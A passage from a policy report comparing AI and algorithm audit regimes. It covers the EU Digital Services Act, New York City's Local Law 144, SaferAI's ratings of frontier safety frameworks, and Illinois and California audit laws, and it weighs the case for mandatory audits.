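| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Before release, with reports usually updated every six months | The developer's case that risks are acceptable | Partly |
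| Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines | Auditor chosen by the company | Yearly | The act's duties, including risk assessment | Partly |
| Local Law 144 | Hiring software in New York City | Independent auditor | Yearly | A formula for comparing groups | Only for bias |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Auditor chosen by the company | Not specified | The company's own controls | No |
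| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Reviewers chosen by Anthropic | Every three to six months, with outside review of some reports | Anthropic's argument about risk | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

### What a compliance auditor would find in company frameworks

Under a law like Illinois's, an audit can be no more demanding than the company's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%, while the median was 18%.

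The ratings were especially low for handling risks that appear after release. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for their process for finding new kinds of risk once people were using their models. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or easier ways to draw out its abilities. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, at 50%, because it said it would consider information that didn't come from testing the model.

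Some companies had thought about parts of the problem:

- Meta scored 75% for feeding newly discovered risks back into its assessments. But its process began only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario from start to finish, so it might have missed a model that made one difficult step much easier.
- Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to take account of better tools and fine-tuning.
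- Naver, a South Korean company, planned to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.
- Anthropic was the only company to set both a fixed time and an amount of extra computing power after which it would test again, which earned it 100% for the frequency of its evaluations. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic's later contract with METR gives the company no veto over publication, so it goes beyond anything in the frameworks.

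SaferAI rated what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also involved judgement, and some companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks. If the ratings are roughly right, though, many companies could pass a compliance audit without looking for new risks, because they never committed to doing so.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks may encourage vaguer promises. Suppose one company promises to repeat its risk assessment every three months and another promises to repeat it "as appropriate". If each waits seven months, an auditor has to report a violation by the first but probably not by the second. SaferAI found that companies often used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions. Illinois reduces this danger slightly by requiring companies to publish and justify any material change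 to a framework, so outsiders can see when a company weakens a promise.

### New York City: few published audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers may use software to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

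The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

**impact ratio = share of the group that the software selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects**

If software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software with a ratio of 0.2 as long as it publishes the figure, although doing so might break other discrimination laws.

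This audit examines how people use the system. It normally uses data from real decisions, so the results can change when different people apply or employers change how they use the software. But employers that use the same software can pool their data, which may hide what happens at any one of them. In this invented example, each employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
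|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 | 70 | 0.78 |

The second employer could publish 0.78, although the software selects women there at only half the rate of men.

The bigger problem is that few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

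The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply, and they don't have to explain a decision that it doesn't. The compliance rate would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 used such software, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

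In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the law. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

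Enforcement relied on complaints, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software played a part, let alone that nobody had audited it. The fines were also small, at most $500 for a first violation. An employer that expected nobody to check could skip the audit to save money and avoid publishing unfavorable results.

### The Digital Services Act: regular audits of uneven depth

The Digital Services Act has a much better record of getting audits done. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of the first audit reports appeared in November 2024, with a second round a year later. The big accounting firms did most of the audits. An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

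This system is better at producing audits than New York City's because the Commission decides who is covered and publishes the list, so a missing report is obvious. The Commission also has only a few dozen services to watch and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of selected audit reports, found that methods varied considerably between auditors and often lacked technical depth. It examined how auditors had checked compliance with rules on advertising to children, advertising based on sensitive data, and the transparency of recommendation algorithms. The study recommends that auditors also test the algorithms directly, for example with automated accounts that behave like users. An auditor who creates a test account for a 14-year-old can check whether the advertisements that appear match the company's policy on advertising to children.

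The platforms' own risk assessments have drawn similar criticism. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first assessments and found too little evidence that the platforms' protections worked. The coalition also thought the platforms had concentrated on harmful posts and paid too little attention to risks from the design of their services. Design may account for most of a chatbot's risk, because a feature such as memory can encourage dependence even if every reply is harmless.

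The assessments were also old by the time they were published. Some that appeared in November 2024 described risks as the companies had seen them in August 2023. An AI provider can replace its main model several times in 15 months. Platforms have a good reason to withhold details that would help people evade their rules, but they could be much quicker to publish a short list of which assumptions still hold.

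X's duties under the act didn't prevent the Grok episode, and a yearly audit couldn't have stopped a craze that spread in days.

### Does the record support mandatory audits?

The main argument for mandatory audits is that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that policymakers are increasingly reaching this conclusion as AI companies' own agents surprise them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that California's laws were only a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

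A legal duty to undergo audits also protects auditors and careful companies. A company can cancel a voluntary audit after a bad result, and a company that pays for a thorough one may lose business to a rival that doesn't. If the law requires both companies to be audited, neither can easily refuse to save money or hide a problem.

The records of the two laws partly support this argument. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that would probably never have commissioned such audits now publish them every year. But New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little if nobody knows whom it covers and nobody checks compliance. Illinois's law looks more like Europe's in this respect, because its thresholds for revenue and computing power are fairly clear, it applies to only a few companies, and those companies must register with the state from 2027.

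Neither record shows that audits reduced harm. To show this, researchers would need to compare similar services with and without audits, but both laws applied to every covered company at once. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat shows that better audits can change what companies do, but that experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, which none of these AI laws does.

Cost, which critics also raise, seems a weak objection to auditing large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit using internal documents and staff interviews costs about $1 million or more. For a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and most of the companies that train such models earn far more. The cost is a bigger burden for a small company that builds on someone else's model and would have to repeat its audit each time the provider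 replaced the model.

Overlapping laws could also make companies pay for the same work more than once. California has tried to prevent this. The state must let companies reuse similar audits where practicable, such as those already done under international standards, according to a guide to its laws on Mondaq (2026). This saves money, but an audit done for another purpose may cover a different version of the system or a different group of users, so someone should check what it covered before accepting it.

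The penalties may be a bigger weakness than the cost. Under Illinois's law, a company that skips one audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, about the price of a decent audit. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, even the $3 million maximum for repeated violations is 0.03% of that revenue. Bad publicity might deter such a company more than the fine.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected more strongly to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because auditors lack objective standards, and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. A supporter of the bill replied that registered auditors could give the public confidence in AI, much as audited accounts give people confidence in businesses.

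Europe's experience partly supports the Chamber, since auditors there used inconsistent methods. But New York City had an exact formula, and its law still produced few published audits, so clear standards aren't enough. Waiting for standards also makes them harder to develop, because auditors learn which methods work partly by using them. A reasonable compromise would be to require audits now of what auditors already know how to check, such as which version a provider serves and whether it investigates incidents. For risks without an agreed measure, such as emotional dependence, auditors could report their evidence without giving a pass or fail.

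The most serious objection, and the one with the best evidence, is that companies will treat audits as box-ticking. The European reports often lacked technical depth, and Illinois's audits could easily lack it too. An auditor could check only that a developer had published its framework, appointed the right staff and filed every report on time, and never use the chatbot itself.

The law could make such an audit much more useful by requiring the auditor to list the main assumptions behind the company's latest risk assessment and say which no longer hold. This would be a fairly small change, and the auditor wouldn't have to estimate the total risk, which may be impossible. In Juniper's case, the auditor would only have to notice that far more users were under 18 than the assessment assumed. The company would then have to redo its assessment or publicly explain why it hadn't.
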